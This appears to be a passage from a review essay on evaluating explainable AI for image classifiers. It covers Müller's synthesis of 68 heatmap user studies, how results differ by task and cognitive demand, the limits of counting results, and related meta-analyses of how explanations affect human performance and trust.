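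The simulator could bypass the explanations when classes had their real names, so the researchers replaced "surgeon" with "Class_0" and so on. The explanations then clearly helped. But part of the simulator's task was now to identify which profession "Class_0" stood for, and a concept with words like "surgery" gives that away without revealing anything unusual about the classifier. An explanation can therefore score well for translating the label. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the 2026 follow-up, confirmed that this problem is serious, since a sham explanation that only named the predicted class beat every real method.

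All of this evidence comes from text. With images, an explanation's usefulness may also depend on how it is displayed, which a text prompt leaves out. CRAFT helped people greatly in one experiment with wolves and not at all in another, possibly because one team showed example crops and the other drew boxes. ConSim ranked CRAFT's factorisation first, but it turns every concept into a list of words, so its ranking can't show which of those experiments to believe. To justify a simulator for image classifiers, researchers would have to show the same pictures in the same layout to people and to a model that can read images, including a sham explanation and images that the classifier gets wrong. They would then need to check whether people and the model rank the explanations in the same order.

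## What 68 studies of heatmaps show together

Heatmaps have improved people's performance in some experiments, reduced it in others and sometimes made no difference, and results have varied even within a single paper. To find out why, the psychologist Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, collected 68 studies from 52 publications and sorted their results by what participants had to do. Earlier reviews had covered every kind of explanation and data, and usually included only a few experiments on heatmaps for images.

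### Which studies Müller counted

To qualify, a study had to show people heatmaps that a real method had made for a real network, and measure performance, such as accuracy, speed or the detection of faults. Müller left out studies that collected only ratings of trust or clarity, studies of text or video, and studies that tested other explanations without comparing them with ordinary heatmaps. She also left out several experiments, including some by Cabitza's group, that did not separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the AI's prediction.

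Such studies are hard to find. Müller searched four databases in February 2024, but only 14 of the 52 publications came from that systematic search. Müller found most of the others by following citations and related work, because abstracts often don't mention that a paper includes a user study. The studies are also rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) identified human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%), although its keyword search may have missed some papers whose abstracts don't mention a user study.

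At least 61.8% of the 68 studies Müller reviewed used laypeople, and another 16.2% gave no information about their participants. Only six studies (8.8%) used experts in the subject of the images. Just 52.9% reported any statistical analysis of how people performed. Müller set no minimum standard of quality, so a careful experiment with hundreds of people counts the same as a small one without statistics.

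She then coded each task by whether it directed people's attention to the AI or to the image. In 37 studies the task focused on the AI, such as predicting its output or looking for its faults. In 27 it focused on the image, such as naming a bird or grading a tumour, and four studies had both kinds of task. AI-focused tasks mostly concern the predictive criterion, and image-focused tasks mostly concern the decision criterion.

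The distinction between AI-focused and image-focused tasks is slight, as Müller admits. She coded HIVE's agreement task as AI-focused and the 2021 experiment with ImageNet photographs and dogs as image-focused, although people in both judged whether a prediction was correct.

The instructions alone don't show what a task demands either. Participants predicted the classifier's label in tasks with wolves, leaves and foxes, but they had to discover a bias in the wolf task, learn a successful strategy in the leaf task and understand mistakes in the fox task. Müller therefore added a code for each study's main cognitive demand. She had to infer it from the descriptions, so another reader might code some studies differently.

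### Why the percentages overlap

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared heatmaps with a baseline without them. Müller reports a benefit in 26 of these (55.3%), a drawback in 14 (29.8%) and no difference in 33 (70.2%). The counts add up to 73 because some studies, at least 13, reported more than one kind of result.

The percentages don't measure the size of an effect. A study in which heatmaps raise accuracy by 20 points would count the same as one in which they help slightly in one of ten conditions, since both show a benefit. For this reason, Müller warns against reading much into these figures.

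Some of the baselines were also weak. Elsewhere in the review, Müller reports that 38 studies (55.9%) had a no-explanation condition, not 47. Part of the gap apparently comes from studies that compared people with random guessing. Four HIVE studies, the 2020 experiment in which people acted as quality testers for animal classifiers, and the bug-finding study with 18 practitioners had no group without explanations, but the review counts all six as showing a benefit. Without them, the share with a benefit would be 20 of 41, or 49%.

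### The pattern by cognitive demand

The table summarises the results for the main kinds of task.

| What people had to do | Example | Effect of heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Find a bias or bug | Wolves recognised by snow | Benefit in most studies |
| Learn new categories | Butterfly species, with heatmaps as feedback | Benefit in both studies |
| Learn the AI's strategy for similar classes | Two families of leaves | Benefit |
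| Work out which features affect the output | Questions about photographs | Mixed |
| Understand why the AI confuses similar classes | Two species of fox | No benefit, sometimes harm |
| Classify everyday objects | Checking an ImageNet label | Benefit only over chance |
| Classify difficult images | Ages of faces, sonar images of mines | Mostly no benefit |

Müller considers the evidence that heatmaps help people find biases the most consistent, and the number of studies supports her view. But some of those studies are weak evidence. One consisted of interviews with developers who already used heatmaps. The blinded study with dog breeds is also among them, although it concluded that explanations can't be relied on to reveal an unsuspected signal. In a 2023 experiment by Achtibat and colleagues, people had to report whether a classifier relied on an artefact in the data. Grad-CAM helped them,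 but with Integrated Gradients they did no better than chance. The experiment with captions written into photographs found no benefit either. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that heatmaps can help people find a fault when it has a visible location and the method marks it clearly.

In category learning, the heatmap is a teaching aid. Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) taught people to recognise butterflies, eye diseases and Chinese characters, with heatmaps as feedback during training. People trained this way were more accurate in a later test, and Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) found a similar benefit. Müller's explanation is that a beginner may see the relevant marking on a wing but not know that it matters. A heatmap shows the beginner which marking matters. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only two studies.

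Shen and Huang (2020), however, found that heatmaps made people less accurate at guessing which wrong label a classifier had given an image. Accuracy fell when the two classes looked alike, which fits the "where, not what" argument, but also when the mistake came from a correlation with the background. The second result is hard to reconcile with Müller's conclusion that heatmaps help people understand mistakes caused by spurious signals.

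In image-focused tasks, people often already know where to look. Chu and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate a person's age from a photograph, and heatmaps didn't help. Everybody knows to look at the face, but it's hard to turn wrinkles into a number of years. Experts who searched sonar images for mines were no more accurate with heatmaps and took longer. Chess players, however, chose better moves with one type of heatmap, which marked the relevant squares. Two other types marked too many squares or too few, and players did worse with them.

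If heatmaps help by showing location, they should be most useful for finding a small target. Older research on visual inspection, such as luggage screening, supports this, since correct highlights consistently improved performance. Müller couldn't test it because the relevant heatmap studies didn't separate the heatmap's effect from the prediction's. The later experiment that showed ophthalmologists boxes around signs of retinopathy did separate them, but it left the effect on accuracy uncertain.

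The same idea may explain why the quality of the heatmap mattered so little. Distorted heatmaps didn't make people worse at estimating ages, presumably because they weren't using the good ones either. In a simulated inspection task, however, people did worse with misplaced highlights than with none. The journal version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), repeats that factors related to the explanation itself had surprisingly little impact. This is a problem for developers of new heatmap methods, since a better heatmap won't help people with a task they don't need one for.

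### Opposite effects for right and wrong predictions

Müller also found a reversal. In AI-focused tasks, heatmaps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, and in image-focused tasks when it was right.

For AI-focused tasks, she adopts an explanation by Yang and colleagues (2021), who use the term belief projection for people's assumption that an image they find easy is also easy for the AI. A heatmap that marks the grass beside a dog can show them that the AI may fail on a photograph they find easy. When the AI is right, this assumption already leads to the correct prediction, so a heatmap adds little and may create needless doubt. Folke and colleagues (2021) found that heatmaps helped people predict the AI's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its output for ordinary images that it classified correctly.

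In image-focused tasks, the heatmap directs the user's search. The heatmap usually points to the relevant place when the AI is right, but when the AI is wrong, it can draw attention to a harmless speck or away from the real target. People make the same errors when they inspect images with other kinds of automatic highlighting.

There is little evidence for the image-focused half. Müller cites the 2019 retinopathy study and four studies in which people learned to distinguish similar classes. But two of those four are the leaf experiments, which she coded as AI-focused.

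Both halves could also come from a shift in what people guess, without people getting better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose people accept 70% of a classifier's correct labels and 70% of its wrong ones, and heatmaps persuade them to accept 80% of each. Accuracy on correct labels rises from 70% to 80%, and accuracy on wrong labels falls from 30% to 20%. Heatmaps then appear to help when the classifier is right, although people have learned nothing from them. In an AI-focused task, heatmaps that make people more suspicious would lower accuracy on correct labels and raise it on wrong ones. This is a realistic possibility, because Müller lists five publications in which heatmaps increased agreement with the AI without making people more accurate.

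### What a count of results can support

Counting how many studies found a benefit, or vote-counting, can give the wrong answer even if every study is reported honestly. Suppose heatmaps had the same real benefit in all 47 studies, but each study was so small that it had only a 40% chance of detecting that benefit. About 28 studies would then report no effect, and a reader would conclude from the count that heatmaps usually fail. Müller's 33 studies with null effects are therefore weak evidence that heatmaps do nothing.

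The count can also exaggerate benefits. If a study compares six useless heatmap methods with a baseline, and the comparisons are independent and uncorrected, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$$

In about half of the publications, the user study evaluated a technical innovation, which gives researchers a reason to emphasise favourable results. Of the 25 studies that compared ordinary heatmaps with extensions or other explanations, 19 found the heatmaps inferior. Müller points out that researchers often design such comparisons to highlight the new method's strengths.

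Some of the studies aren't independent. The review counts the three CRAFT experiments separately from the earlier ones with wolves, leaves and foxes. But the new participants in the CRAFT experiments saw concept-based explanations, so the CRAFT paper's results for ordinary heatmaps apparently come from the earlier experiments. If so, the benefit for learning the AI's strategy rests on one leaf experiment instead of two. Müller also codes the fox result as a null effect for one paper and a negative effect for the other.

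A count can still show that heatmaps don't always help, and suggest where to look for benefits. The pattern by cognitive demand is only a suggestion, because Müller derived the categories from the results she was trying to explain. To test it, researchers would need to state in advance which tasks depend on location, then compare tasks that are otherwise alike.

### Broader reviews and meta-analyses

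*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers on all kinds of explanation and data. It too found mixed effects on how well people could predict or understand a model. About half of the papers that compared explanations with no explanation or with random ones found that explanations increased trust. For joint decisions, the summary table lists nine papers as positive and three as not positive, with one paper in both groups. Rong and colleagues warn that a study without a no-explanation baseline will always find a best method among those it compares, even if none of them helps.

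A meta-analysis avoids some of the problems of counting by averaging the sizes of effects and giving more weight to precise studies. To combine different tasks, researchers use the standardised mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{a}_E - \bar{a}_0}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}_E$ and $\bar{a}_0$ are the average accuracies with and without explanations, and $s$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across people. If $s$ is 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.1 is a gain of one percentage point.

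*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined nine articles. AI predictions with explanations improved decisions by 0.59 compared with no AI, but by only 0.07 compared with AI predictions alone (95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30). Only two of the articles used images, and neither tested heatmaps; in one, the explanation was only the AI's certainty.

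*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered three times as many articles and reached nearly the same result. The gain was 0.52 over no support and 0.09 over predictions alone, this time with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. So explanations seem to help on average, but by about one percentage point if people's accuracies vary as in the example above. Even that may be too high, because the gain over predictions alone was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). The type of explanation made no significant difference.

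This agrees with Müller's finding that heatmaps rarely help people classify images. But it can't confirm or refute the rest of her pattern, because Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output and studies that gave explanations only as preparation for a later task. This removed many of the tasks in which Müller found benefits. Also, most of the data weren't images, so the average may not apply to heatmaps.

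Haag's collection also includes evidence against Müller's pessimism about difficult images. In three experiments from 2023 and 2024, by overlapping teams, people decided whether mushrooms were edible and whether to take them home. In one, at a public art festival, visitors who saw heatmaps did better than those who saw only the AI's output and confidence. Explanations also helped in the other two, and similar examples worked best in one of them. These experiments, which Müller's review doesn't include, are a good reason not to dismiss heatmaps for every task that requires expert knowledge.

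Haag explains the variation with cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task. Müller's account is similar, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that the effect of AI support depends on the task. But fit is easy to claim after an explanation has succeeded, so the theory will be more useful once somebody measures fit beforehand and predicts the result correctly.

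Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. If explanations raise trust while adding only about 0.09 to performance, some of the extra trust is probably unwarranted.

Few studies have tested whether people would gain more from explanations if they also learned from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies in which participants received performance feedback during the main task. Only two of these had people label or classify images both with and without explanations.
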